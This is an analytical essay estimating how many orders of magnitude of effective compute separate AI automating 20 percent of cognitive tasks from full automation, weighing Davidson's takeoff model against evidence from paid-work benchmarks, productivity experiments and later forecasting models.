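The total could therefore range from about 4 to 15 OOMs, which is wider than Davidson's range for the gap itself. Even typical estimates of two- to sixfold a year give totals from 5 to 9 OOMs.

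If we start from GPT-3 and use the last column, threefold yearly progress brings AI to about 10^30.5 2020-FLOP by 2026, which is short of the 10³² that Davidson's central scenario gives for 20 percent automation. Sixfold progress brings it to 10^32.3, slightly above that level. Sixtyfold progress brings it to more than 10³⁸, well above his 10³⁶ for AGI, although AI still can't match professionals at some kinds of work. Either the sixtyfold rate doesn't apply to cognitive work in general, or AGI needs far more effective compute than Davidson thought.

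### When the old method can't catch up

All these estimates assume that an older method could match a newer one with enough compute. Chess shows how misleading this assumption can be. Paul Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman commissioned a comparison between two chess programs, Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses the comparison to address two questions that sound alike but have very different answers.

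Stockfish needed 100 to 500 times less compute than Fritz to play equally well, or two to three OOMs, depending on how much compute Fritz had. By extrapolation, Fritz would have needed over ten OOMs more compute to play as well as Stockfish at its best. Both figures are for compute used during play, but the same difference between them could arise in training.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much less compute a new model needs to match an old one. Davidson's scale, 2020-FLOP, instead depends on how much compute 2020 methods would need to do what AI does now. Yearly rates of algorithmic progress could therefore greatly understate how far AI has moved on his scale. Davidson acknowledges that sudden gains of this kind are "at odds with our formalism", in which the compute needed for any ability falls gradually. He adds that a better account might imply that no one could have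 trained AGI with 10³⁶ FLOP and 2020 algorithms.

The second question has no answer if scores under the old method level off below what the new one reaches. There is then no value of C′, and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suspected that step-by-step reasoning was this sort of advance, because it makes a model do something different rather than do the same thing more efficiently.

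Davidson gives his imagined developers of 2020 two to five years, which partly solves the problem. They might have discovered the method behind reasoning models in that time, since OpenAI released its first one in late 2024, but AGI may depend on ideas that would take them longer to find.

Even when the old method could catch up, the gap may be much wider under one method than the other. Suppose that under a new method each doubling of compute improves AI as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Three OOMs of old compute then correspond to 0.3 OOMs of new compute, and a gap of four OOMs shrinks to 0.4. The difference in ability is the same, but once developers have the new method, they need only 0.4 OOMs more compute to close it.

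A forecaster could avoid this problem by measuring the gap using the methods available when AI reaches the 20 percent mark and a fixed limit on inference compute. The result would be more useful for predicting how long it takes to get from 20 percent to full automation. But most of the evidence about the gap comes from older models that answered without reasoning at length, and nobody knows how to convert it reliably to this measure.

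## Estimating the gap from AI performance on paid work

Davidson defines the gap in terms of paid work, so the most direct way to estimate it is to test how much paid work AI can do at different levels of effective compute. A single test isn't enough. If AI can do 5 percent of cognitive tasks at 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP, we know one point on the automation curve, but the rest of the curve could span three orders of magnitude (OOMs) or ten. Two tests at different levels of compute also give a slope:

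slope = (second share − first share) ÷ OOMs between the two tests

If the curve is a straight line, the gap is 80 percentage points divided by this slope. If it is S-shaped, the quantity that rises steadily is the log-odds of each share p, which is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The log-odds are −1.39 at 20 percent and 2.94 at 95 percent, so:

gap from 20 to 95 percent = 4.33 ÷ (rise in log-odds per OOM)

Developers don't disclose enough to calculate the effective compute gaps between most of the models in these tests. The conversions below therefore assume that effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year, the rate from the 2025 revision of Davidson's model. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, every gap would be over a quarter larger.

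### Extrapolating from revenue

In 2023, spending on AI was the best available measure of how much work it did. Davidson used the market estimates in his summary for Open Philanthropy to put AI's share of cognitive tasks below 1 percent. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If each OOM doubles the share of work that AI can do, as the doubling of AI's value every two years suggested, then:

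OOMs to reach 20 percent = log₂(20 percent ÷ current share)

Going from 1 percent of tasks to 20 percent takes 4.3 orders of magnitude, which puts the 20 percent mark at about 6 × 10²⁸ 2020-FLOP. AI was below 1 percent, so the mark should be higher. The highest market estimate, $100 billion a year, corresponds to 0.2 percent of tasks and puts the mark at about 10³¹. The lowest, $10 billion a year, puts it above 10³⁴. Davidson's central figure of 10³² lies between the two.

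Revenue has since grown faster than he assumed. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, using accounts compiled by Exponential View, puts generative AI revenue as of 2026 at $110 billion over the previous 12 months and $175 billion a year at the latest pace. These figures avoid counting the same money twice. When a customer pays $100 for the coding tool Cursor, about $60 goes to a model developer and about $30 of that goes to a cloud provider, so adding up the companies' revenues would give $190.

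If revenue grew steadily, the two figures imply growth of about 2.75-fold a year, or one doubling every eight months. Effective compute would grow by about 0.75 OOMs in those eight months. At this rate, AI revenue would reach $10 trillion, Davidson's value for 20 percent of tasks, after another 4.4 OOMs. Going from 20 to 100 percent would then take 1.7 OOMs, compared with 2.3 at Davidson's rate of one doubling per OOM.

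Effective compute probably passed 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the start of 2025, but AI revenue in 2026 was less than 2 percent of $10 trillion. This is consistent with Davidson's extrapolation, because that compute figure was only a lower limit and AI may be able to do more work than firms give it.

Revenue also understates AI's share of work if AI is priced below human labor. If customers pay a tenth of what people would have charged, $175 billion in revenue represents $1.75 trillion of work, and AI's share is 3.5 percent instead of 0.35 percent. A constant discount would shift the whole curve without changing its slope. Adoption is a bigger problem because revenue can double when more firms start using an existing model, with no additional training compute, which makes the slope look too steep and the gap too narrow.

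### One measurement and an assumed width

The 2025 revision of Davidson's model starts from what AI could do in one occupation, AI research, rather than from revenue. It estimates that the best models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5 percent of that work, with a plausible range of 1 to 10 percent. It puts their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP, measured against the algorithms of 2022. The same training would be roughly 10²⁸ in 2020-FLOP, but the choice of base year doesn't affect the width of the gap.

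The 2.5 percent figure is a judgement based on indirect evidence. METR had found that mid-2024 models did about as well on research and software tasks as a fairly good researcher working for 30 minutes. On a later set of AI research problems, the best models matched people who had about four hours. Researchers interviewed by Epoch AI disagreed about when AI would automate their work, but expected software engineering to be automated first.

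The revision uses Davidson's curve to get from 2.5 percent to full automation. The curve has two OOMs between 1 and 20 percent and four more between 20 and 100, so 5.3 OOMs remain from 2.5 percent, which puts full automation at 2 × 10³² instead of Davidson's 10³⁶. In his simulation, this change alone moved full automation from 2040 to 2032. Together with faster growth in compute and algorithms, it moved the date to late 2028.

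The lower requirement looks like new evidence about the gap, but the revision assumes the width of the gap from the start. It moves the whole curve to fit one measurement and then reads off where the curve ends. The author's other scenarios change the width as well:

| Scenario | Share of AI research that 2024 models could automate | Assumed distance from 1 to 100 percent | Gap from 20 to 100 percent | Full automation |
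|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 percent | 4.5 OOMs | 3 OOMs | End of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5 percent | 6 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 2027 or 2028 |
| Conservative | 1 percent | 8 OOMs | 5.3 OOMs | 2035 or 2036 |

The fourth column assumes that two-thirds of each distance lies above 20 percent, as on Davidson's curve. The widths are also choices. The aggressive scenario uses 4.5 OOMs so that full automation takes less compute without an implausibly high starting share, and the conservative scenario uses 8 OOMs to represent a longer tail of hard tasks.

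These choices matter more than the measurement. With a distance of six OOMs, raising the starting share from 1 to 10 percent lowers the requirement for full automation by only about one OOM. Raising the distance from 4.5 to 8 OOMs increases the requirement by up to 3.5 OOMs.

By December 2026, AI still couldn't match professionals at some kinds of work, so the aggressive scenario was too fast. But that scenario also assumed a high starting share and no slowdown in the growth of compute or algorithms, and we can't tell from its failure which assumption was wrong.

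A second measurement of the share of work AI can do could test the width of the gap. Suppose AI could do 2.5 percent of the work in late 2024 and effective compute then grew by 2.2 OOMs in two years. On Davidson's curve, AI should now be able to do 41 percent if the gap is three OOMs, 29 percent if it is four and 19 percent if it is 5.3. Both measurements would have to be fairly accurate. If the true starting share was 10 percent and the gap is 5.3 OOMs, AI should now be able to do 34 percent, and someone who believed the 2.5 percent figure would wrongly infer a gap narrower than four OOMs.

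Davidson expects AI to automate AI research somewhat sooner than the rest of the economy, so automating 2.5 percent of AI research may correspond to automating a smaller share of all paid work.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to providing two measurements on the same work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architecture, product design, animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 per project.

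An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished work, which human judges compare with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent had a rate of 2.5 percent. By July 2026, the rate had reached 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

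Fable 5 came out about eight months after the first result, so effective compute should have grown by about 0.7 OOMs. The gap then depends on which curve we draw through the two points:

| Shape of the curve | End point | Gap from 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Each OOM multiplies the share by the same factor | 100 percent | 0.6 OOMs |
| S-shaped (logistic) | 95 percent | 1.6 OOMs |
| S-shaped (logistic) | 99 percent | 2.2 OOMs |
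| Davidson's curve | 100 percent | 2.2 OOMs |
| Straight line | 100 percent | 4.4 OOMs |

All five estimates use the same data. They differ because both measurements fall below 20 percent, so the entire gap has to be extrapolated. Chance adds to the uncertainty. A 2.5 percent success rate on 240 projects is only six successes, so the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 1 to 5 percent.

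Part of the increase also came from a better setup. For the 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs and, where useful, a powerful GPU. It also added a separate critic agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other models. If half of the rise in log-odds came from these changes, the S-shaped curve gives a gap of 3.2 OOMs to 95 percent, twice the original estimate.

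On the other hand, Davidson's imagined developers of 2020 get several years to experiment, and they might have thought of a critic too. In that case the improvement counts as growth in effective compute, but the growth rate of 1.1 OOMs a year may not include all of it. If effective compute grew more between the two tests, the gap would again be wider.

The estimate also depends heavily on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on earlier models, which had passed 3.3 percent of the time. The judge then passed Opus 4.8 on 18.8 percent of projects, more than twice the rate from human judges. It ranked the models almost correctly, but using its verdicts would have made the rise in log-odds about twice as large and the gap half as wide. One reason for the discrepancy is that a judge has to open the files to find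 some of the faults. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures.

### Single tasks that workers judge

The Remote Labor Index covers work that people sell online as projects. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, cover far more occupations but ask for much less work in each. They started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, and had GPT-4 select the tasks where a language model might save at least a tenth of the time, which was about 63 percent of them. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do the task.

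The researchers gave these examples to 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

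Across all the models, 60 percent of answers were good enough to use. The success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for a tenfold increase in the time a task would take a person. This is a fall of 0.27 in log-odds, compared with 1.08 in METR's tests.

If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, each new model suddenly succeeds at tasks that earlier models almost always failed, which is the crashing wave in the paper's title. If success falls only slightly with length, new models improve gradually on short and long tasks together, which is the tide. Mertens and colleagues found the second pattern for old and new models, and for most kinds of occupation.

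The best models passed about 60 percent of the time on 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024, and just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The main results don't relate success to training compute, but effective compute should have grown by about 1.4 OOMs in those five quarters. The log-odds rose by 0.44, or 0.32 per OOM:

gap from 20 to 95 percent = 4.33 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 13.5 OOMs

A straight line gives 11 OOMs. Both are far above Davidson's upper limit of eight, and several times what the Remote Labor Index implies.

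The same rate suggests that task length matters much less than in METR's data. Going from one working day to one working year would lower the log-odds by about 0.65, and two OOMs of compute would offset that drop. Comparable estimates from time horizons ranged from 3.4 to 7.9 OOMs. But few of the survey's tasks take people more than a week, so a working year is well outside the data.

The gap is probably narrower than 13.5 OOMs, because disagreement between raters flattens the curve. If raters misjudged one answer in five, the measured rates of 60 and 70 percent would correspond to true rates of 67 and 83 percent, and the gap would fall to 6.5 OOMs. Mertens and colleagues doubt that noise biased their estimates much, but converting those estimates to compute makes the result very sensitive to noise.

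The survey also has no human answers for comparison. If professionals' own work would pass only 85 percent of the time, AI would match them at 85 percent rather than 95 percent, and the gap from 20 percent would be about 10 OOMs.

A more basic problem is that a pass rate doesn't measure the share of tasks AI can automate. A 60 percent pass rate could mean that AI always succeeds at 60 percent of tasks and always fails at the rest, or that it succeeds 60 percent of the time at every task. In the second case, an organisation might not be able to hand over any of the tasks. Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, quotes Mertens as cautioning against treating the success rates as the share of tasks that AI can or should automate today.

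The survey also gives some reason to doubt that effective compute can be measured on a single scale. Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, whereas newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every task length. If extra size and better algorithms were interchangeable, as a single scale requires, both comparisons should show the same pattern. However, the size groups are broad, and the larger models may differ from the smaller ones in other ways.

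### People working with AI

Economists often measure how much AI helps people instead of how much it can do alone. Ali Merali's experiments are especially relevant because they compare models with different amounts of training compute. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks using one of 13 language models or no AI. When models had ten times the training compute, translators worked 12.3 percent faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations.

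A second experiment, reported in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), gave more varied work to over 500 other professionals (consultants, data analysts and managers), again with 13 models and a control group. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a report, analysing a trial and making slides. Each year of progress in AI cut the time by about 8 percent. A tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6 percent, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

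We could treat time saved as work that AI has taken over. The gap is then the compute needed to reduce the time a person spends from 80 percent of the original to 5 percent, a factor of 16:

OOMs needed = ln 16 ÷ (fall in log time per OOM)

This gives 24 OOMs for the translators and about 46 for the other professionals. Neither is a believable estimate of the gap. Someone using a chatbot still has to read the task, write instructions, check the answer and put it in the right place, and a better model does little to shorten those steps. If AI could do the whole task, most of those steps would disappear at once.

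The quality of the work supports this explanation. Merali also graded the models' unaided answers to the analytical tasks. On a scale of 0 to 7, these grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6. People averaged 3.5 working alone and about 4.3 working with AI, whichever model they had. They therefore improved the weakest models' answers and made the strongest models' answers worse.

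The grades for AI alone give a more sensible conversion. In the experiment, work had to score at least 2 to earn any pay and at least 5 to earn a bonus. Going from 2 to 5 takes:

3 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 5.9 OOMs of training compute

The models with more compute were mostly newer and had better algorithms too. If raw compute grew about sixfold a year, as Merali estimates, and algorithms improved threefold a year, the same step takes about 9.5 OOMs of effective compute. This range is at best a rough proxy for the gap, because a rise in the average grade on a few short tasks doesn't show how many kinds of work AI has mastered.

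AI raised earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants could only exchange text with the AI and had to operate the software themselves, so agents that control a computer might do considerably better.

### Why the tests disagree

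The same model can perform very differently on two tests that both use professionals' work as the standard. GPT-5.2 completed only 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Yet by early 2026 it had reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic work from 44 occupations, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

| Test | Unit of work | What counts as success | Result |
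|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | A text task with all the information supplied | A worker thinks a manager would use the answer without edits | Just over 70 percent on 90-minute tasks (2025) |
| GDPval | A well-defined piece of work | It compares well with an expert's version | Parity with experts (early 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A complete freelance project with files | It is at least as good as the professional's version | 15.8 percent (July 2026) |

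Much of the difference comes from how neatly the test presents the work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on tests like GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rise. But they point out that even these tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole digital job. In a real job, someone has to work out what the task is and find the relevant facts.

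In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tested AI on three tasks from his own job. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive economic model as a working website, but the site's forecasts were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many small faults after about 40 comments that he would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into a publishing site but invented the footnotes. He thought AI would have an even chance of doing the first task by late 2027, the second by around the start of 2029 and the third by mid-2028. At 1.1 OOMs a year, he expected two to three OOMs between parity on a tidy test and usable results on his own work.

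The article-copying task took him two hours, and he thought the website would take a person several days, yet he expected AI to manage the website first. Similarly, AI's success rate on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer, and AI still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

Text-only tests also change which occupations look easy for AI. Mertens and colleagues report the highest success rate, 69 percent, for installation, maintenance and repair, and the lowest, 50 percent, for legal work. Erdil expected car mechanics to be among the last workers AI could replace. Both can be right, because the survey tests AI on writing about repairs, not on doing them. Davidson's definition includes the mental part of doing a repair, so a text-only test misses some of the tasks that may determine the upper end of the gap.

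The standard of quality also matters, but it affects AI's current position on the curve more than the width of the gap. In Mertens and colleagues' survey, 60 percent of answers were usable, 50 percent were as good as an average worker's and 27 percent were better. At the pace of improvement for usable answers, getting from 27 to 60 percent takes about four OOMs. But a higher standard delays both 20 percent and full automation. Progress was somewhat faster at the highest standard, where the survey's figures imply a gap of roughly 10 OOMs, compared with 13.5 for usable answers.

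The estimated width of the gap depends on whether success is measured on whole projects or single steps. Suppose a freelance project has ten equally hard steps and fails if any step fails. A 2.5 percent success rate on projects then implies 69 percent on each step, and 15.8 percent implies 83 percent. Using the step rates, the gap from 20 to 95 percent is about four OOMs, compared with 1.6 using the project rates. Davidson's tasks are the smallest pieces of work, which supports the wider estimate. But he also requires that organisations could hand these tasks to AI within a year, which may not be possible for steps that AI gets wrong a sixth of the time.

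The tests don't establish whether AI has reached the 20 percent starting point. Seventy percent of the 63 percent of tasks that passed the survey's screening would be 44 percent, well above that mark, but the best agent on the Remote Labor Index was still below 20 percent in July 2026. If AI passed 20 percent in mid-2024 rather than mid-2027, the gap to any given AGI training requirement would be 3.3 OOMs wider, because effective compute would have grown by that much between those dates.

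## How the evidence is combined and why the range is so wide

Even direct tests of paid work can give estimates of the gap from less than one order of magnitude (OOM) to more than 13. Davidson, who had no such tests in 2023, combined eight weaker considerations into a best guess of about four OOMs and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

### Eight considerations and their weights

The *Takeoff speeds report* summarises the considerations in a table, with a weight from 1 to 5 for each:

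| Consideration | Davidson's conclusion about the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that AGI requires | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of the best AI in 2022 | Restricts where the gap can start | 3 |
| Training horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 (more if AGI takes a lot of compute) |
| Differences in compute between kinds of task | More than 3 OOMs; best guess 5; 8 plausible | 4 |
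| Improvement with compute within one kind of task | More than 4 OOMs; best guess 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and ability across animals | Best guess 3 OOMs; 1 plausible | 2 |
| Brain size and ability among humans | Best guess 2 to 3 OOMs; 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Narrower than otherwise | 4 |

Only five of the eight rows contain an estimate of the width. If we use 5 for training horizon length and 2.5 for human brain size, their weighted average is:

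(2 × 5 + 4 × 5 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2.5) ÷ 14 ≈ 4.2 OOMs

This is close to Davidson's answer of four OOMs, which he says in a footnote was partly informed by a weighted average of an adjusted version of the table. The difficulty of automating part of a job has a weight of 4 but no value, so including it requires a guess. A value of 3.4 OOMs brings the average to exactly four, and a value of one brings it to 3.5.

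In his summary, Davidson also explains the judgement by saying that a gap below about two OOMs seemed to him inconsistent with how AI improves with compute and how uneven its abilities are, and a gap much above five with how intelligence varies with brain size in humans and chimpanzees. He was using the machine-learning evidence to rule out the lowest values and the brain evidence to rule out the highest, rather than averaging the two.

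The exact weights turn out to matter little. The table below recalculates the average, counting training horizon length as machine-learning evidence:

| Weighting | Average |
|---|---|
| Davidson's weights | 4.2 OOMs |
| Equal weights | 4.1 OOMs |
| Brain evidence counts double | 3.8 OOMs |
| Machine-learning evidence counts double | 4.5 OOMs |
| Brain evidence only | 2.7 OOMs |
| Machine-learning evidence only | 5.0 OOMs |

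Dropping one kind of evidence and averaging the rest still gives an answer well inside Davidson's range. The range is wider than the spread of these averages because it allows for one consideration being right and the others being misleading. Its ends are close to the most extreme values in his table, which are 0.5 OOMs, based on human brains, and 8 OOMs, based on the differences between kinds of task.

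### Limits on the gap

If AI can't yet do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, the gap can't be wider than the distance from today's largest training run to AGI. Davidson's median for the AGI training requirement is 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP. He took Cotra's median of 10³⁵ for AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, and added one OOM because AGI is harder. The largest training run he knew of in July 2022, Google's PaLM, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The difference is 11.5 OOMs, which the *Takeoff speeds report* rounds to 12.

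Davidson's summary gives this limit as 7.5 OOMs, which doesn't follow from the figures beside it. It would follow from a starting point of 3 × 10²⁸, which he gets in the full report by extrapolating the growth of AI's economic value, so he may have mixed up the two starting points.

AI was still weak in 2022, so Davidson put the 20 percent mark above 10²⁷ and probably above 10²⁸, which lowers the limit further. The last row of the table shows the updated calculation, which uses the earlier estimate that effective compute reached about 10^30.5 by mid-2026 if algorithms improved threefold a year.

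| Assumption about the 20 percent mark | Widest gap if AGI takes 10³⁶ |
|---|---|
| Above 3 × 10²⁴ (the largest run in 2022) | 11.5 OOMs |
| Above 10²⁷ (Davidson's cautious view) | 9 OOMs |
| Above 10²⁸ (his more likely view) | 8 OOMs |
| Above 3 × 10²⁸ (from AI's economic value) | 7.5 OOMs |
| Above 10^30.5 (if AI was still below 20 percent in mid-2026) | 5.5 OOMs |

With algorithmic progress of twofold or sixfold a year, the last figure becomes 6.5 or 3.7 OOMs. It also depends on AGI still requiring 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP. The 2025 revision of Davidson's model implies a requirement of about 2 × 10³³, which would leave only 2.8 OOMs. But the revised requirement is itself based on an assumed width for the gap, so using it to limit that width would be circular.

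None of the rows gives a lower limit on the gap. In 2022, it was still possible that AI would automate less than 20 percent of cognitive tasks until just before AGI. We can now estimate the lower limit slightly better, whether AI is above or below 20 percent today.

Suppose first that AI could do between 5 and 20 percent of tasks in mid-2026. On Davidson's automation curve, the distance to AGI, measured in OOMs, is 1.36 times as large from 5 percent as from 20 percent. The gap between 20 percent and full automation must then be 74 to 100 percent of the distance that remained in mid-2026. That is 4.1 to 5.5 OOMs if AGI takes 10³⁶ effective FLOP, or 1.8 to 2.5 OOMs if it takes 10³³.

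If AI instead passed 20 percent in mid-2024, developers had already covered 2.2 OOMs of the gap by mid-2026 without reaching AGI. The full gap is then more than 2.2 OOMs however much compute AGI requires, and it is 7.7 OOMs if AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP. The lowest part of Davidson's range now looks hard to defend unless AI is still below 20 percent and AGI is fairly close.

### How the AGI requirement changes the estimate

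Davidson's best guess of four OOMs is his estimate before considering how much compute AGI requires. If AGI requires 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP, he expects a gap of two to three OOMs, because there is little room for a wider gap between the AI of 2022 and AGI. If it requires 10³⁸ or more, he expects five to six OOMs, partly because of long training horizons.

The scenarios in his summary follow the same pattern:

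| AGI training requirement | Gap | Implied 20 percent mark |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2 to 3 OOMs | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ |
| 10³³ | 3 OOMs | 10³⁰ |
| 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs | 10³² |
| 10³⁹ | 6 OOMs | 10³³ |

From the first row to the last, the AGI requirement rises by nine OOMs and the gap by about 3.5. So each extra OOM needed for AGI widens the gap by about 0.4 OOMs on average and raises the requirement for 20 percent automation by the other 0.6. The first row is probably obsolete, since effective compute seems to have passed 10³⁰ FLOP without producing AGI.

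Davidson built this relationship into 10,000 simulations of takeoff, each with randomly drawn values for the model's inputs. For most inputs, he chose a best guess, a lower value and a higher value. Half the draws fell between the lower value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the higher value. The median gap therefore started at his best guess of four OOMs.

Some draws contradicted what people already knew about AI. For example, if AGI takes 10³⁰ FLOP and the gap is six OOMs, AI can do a fifth of all cognitive work at 10²⁴ FLOP, which PaLM had already exceeded. Davidson redrew the inputs until a simulation no longer implied that existing AI could automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research and development. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs.

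We can estimate which gaps passed the first part of this test. On his automation curve, the distance from 1 percent of tasks to AGI is about 1.47 times the gap, so:

widest gap allowed ≈ (OOMs from the largest training run to AGI) ÷ 1.47

The resulting gap is 3.7 OOMs if AGI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train, 5.8 if it takes 10³³ and 7.8 if it takes 10³⁶. The test removed many wide gaps when AGI needed relatively little training compute, and hardly any when it needed a lot.

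The median also fell because Davidson kept the AGI requirement fixed and redrew only the gap and the other inputs to remove contradictions. Cotra had already raised her estimates of the requirement to reflect how far AI seemed to be from transforming the economy, and he didn't want to count that evidence twice. This is reasonable, but if he had redrawn the requirement too, some simulations would have passed with a higher requirement and the same wide gap, so the median would probably have fallen by less.

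### What the gap does to takeoff speed

Only the AGI requirement affected takeoff speed more than the gap did. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a median gap of three to four OOMs and set out three cases:

| Case | Gap | Speed | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 OOM | 2 OOMs a year | 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs a year | 3 years |
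| Conservative | 8 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs a year | 16 years |

The longest takeoff is 32 times the shortest. Differences in the gap account for a factor of eight, and differences in speed for a factor of four. In the full simulations, the median takeoff was 2.9 years, and 80 percent of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

Davidson ranked the inputs by changing one at a time while holding the rest fixed. A reviewer objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that this can mislead, because an input may matter much more when the others are far from their default values. The reviewer suggested averaging the effect of each input over all plausible values of the others.

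### How later models set the gap

Later forecasters have changed the starting point, the end point and the shape of the curve between them, but their ranges are no narrower.

Epoch AI's *GATE* measures the gap from the easiest task that AI can't yet do and expresses it as a fraction of the distance to full automation. The default fraction is 0.52, or about six OOMs, and the range of 0.4 to 0.8 is roughly 4.6 to 9.2 OOMs. About four-fifths of the gap lies above 20 percent automation, so by Davidson's definition the default is about 4.8 OOMs and the range is 3.7 to 7.4.

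*GATE* also has an optional setting in which investors don't know how compute translates into automation and revise their beliefs as they see results. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to discourage investment. If so, not knowing the size of the gap could slow progress from 20 percent to full automation.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) concerns AI research rather than all cognitive work. It uses the same S-shaped (logistic) curve as the benchmark calculations. METR assumes that going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes between 0.65 and 1.8 OOMs of effective compute, which gives:

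| From 20 percent to | Steepest curve | Shallowest curve |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 2.8 OOMs | 7.9 OOMs |
| 99 percent | 3.9 OOMs | 10.9 OOMs |
| 99.9 percent | 5.4 OOMs | 15.1 OOMs |

The first row is very close to Davidson's range, apart from its lowest values. But it isn't independent confirmation, because METR describes its inputs as educated guesses drawn from other forecasting models and asking around. The gap for all cognitive tasks could also be wider, since AI research may be easier to automate than most work.

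METR's curve never reaches 100 percent. METR based its forecast on a more detailed one, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). According to METR, that model's curve for coding levels off at 105 percent by default, so AI can automate all coding with a finite amount of compute. If we apply this ceiling to METR's range of steepness, going from 20 to 100 percent takes 2.9 to 8.1 OOMs. METR calls the 105 percent ceiling "somewhat arbitrary", and it is hard to see what evidence could support one ceiling over another.

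The AI Futures Model also relies on time horizons. METR found that the forecast date for automating coding could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on whether successive doublings of the time horizon are assumed to become easier. METR therefore left time horizons out and directly estimated the share of work that is automated. It put that share at 25 to 50 percent of AI research in January 2026, because it thought AI was making researchers 1.33 to 2 times as productive.

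This estimate is much higher than the 2.5 percent that the 2025 revision of Davidson's model assumed for late 2024. The forecasters probably meant different things by "automated". A researcher can become a third more productive with AI's help while still having to direct and check nearly everything it does. If both figures used the same definition and were right, AI research would have gone from 2.5 percent to at least 25 percent automated in little more than one OOM of effective compute, and the gap would be only about two OOMs on an S-shaped curve.

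### Averaging answers to different questions

The gap depends on how much tasks differ in difficulty for AI. Comparisons between kinds of task measure this directly, while most of the other evidence is about something related, such as general difficulty (IQ), skill at a single game (Go) or the compute needed to get feedback (training horizons).

If two considerations describe separate causes of difficulty, we should combine the causes instead of averaging the estimates. Suppose that general difficulty spreads tasks over 2.5 OOMs, and that AI's particular strengths and weaknesses spread them over five. If the two are unrelated, the total spread is roughly:

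√(2.5² + 5²) ≈ 5.6 OOMs

If the tasks that are hardest in general are also the ones that suit AI least, the total is 7.5 OOMs. The simple average is 3.75, which is less than the five OOMs from AI's unevenness alone. These totals are somewhat too high, because benchmarks that are hard for AI are often hard in general too, so the five OOMs already include some general difficulty. But the calculation shows why an average can be too low even if every number in it is right.

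The reviewer wanted Davidson to drop much of the evidence from single fields and rely more on comparisons between fields. This would bring the estimate to about five orders of magnitude, or higher if work that needs a lot of reinforcement learning takes extra compute.

### Treating lower limits as estimates

Davidson says several of his figures are probably too low. The reviewer argued that he shouldn't average such figures. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two OOMs and another shows that it is at least four, the gap is at least four, and the first argument is no reason to lower that estimate.

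By this rule, the three lower limits in Davidson's table (three, four and five OOMs) imply a gap of at least five OOMs. He accepts a lower overall estimate of four because the limit of five comes from training horizon length, which he gives little weight.

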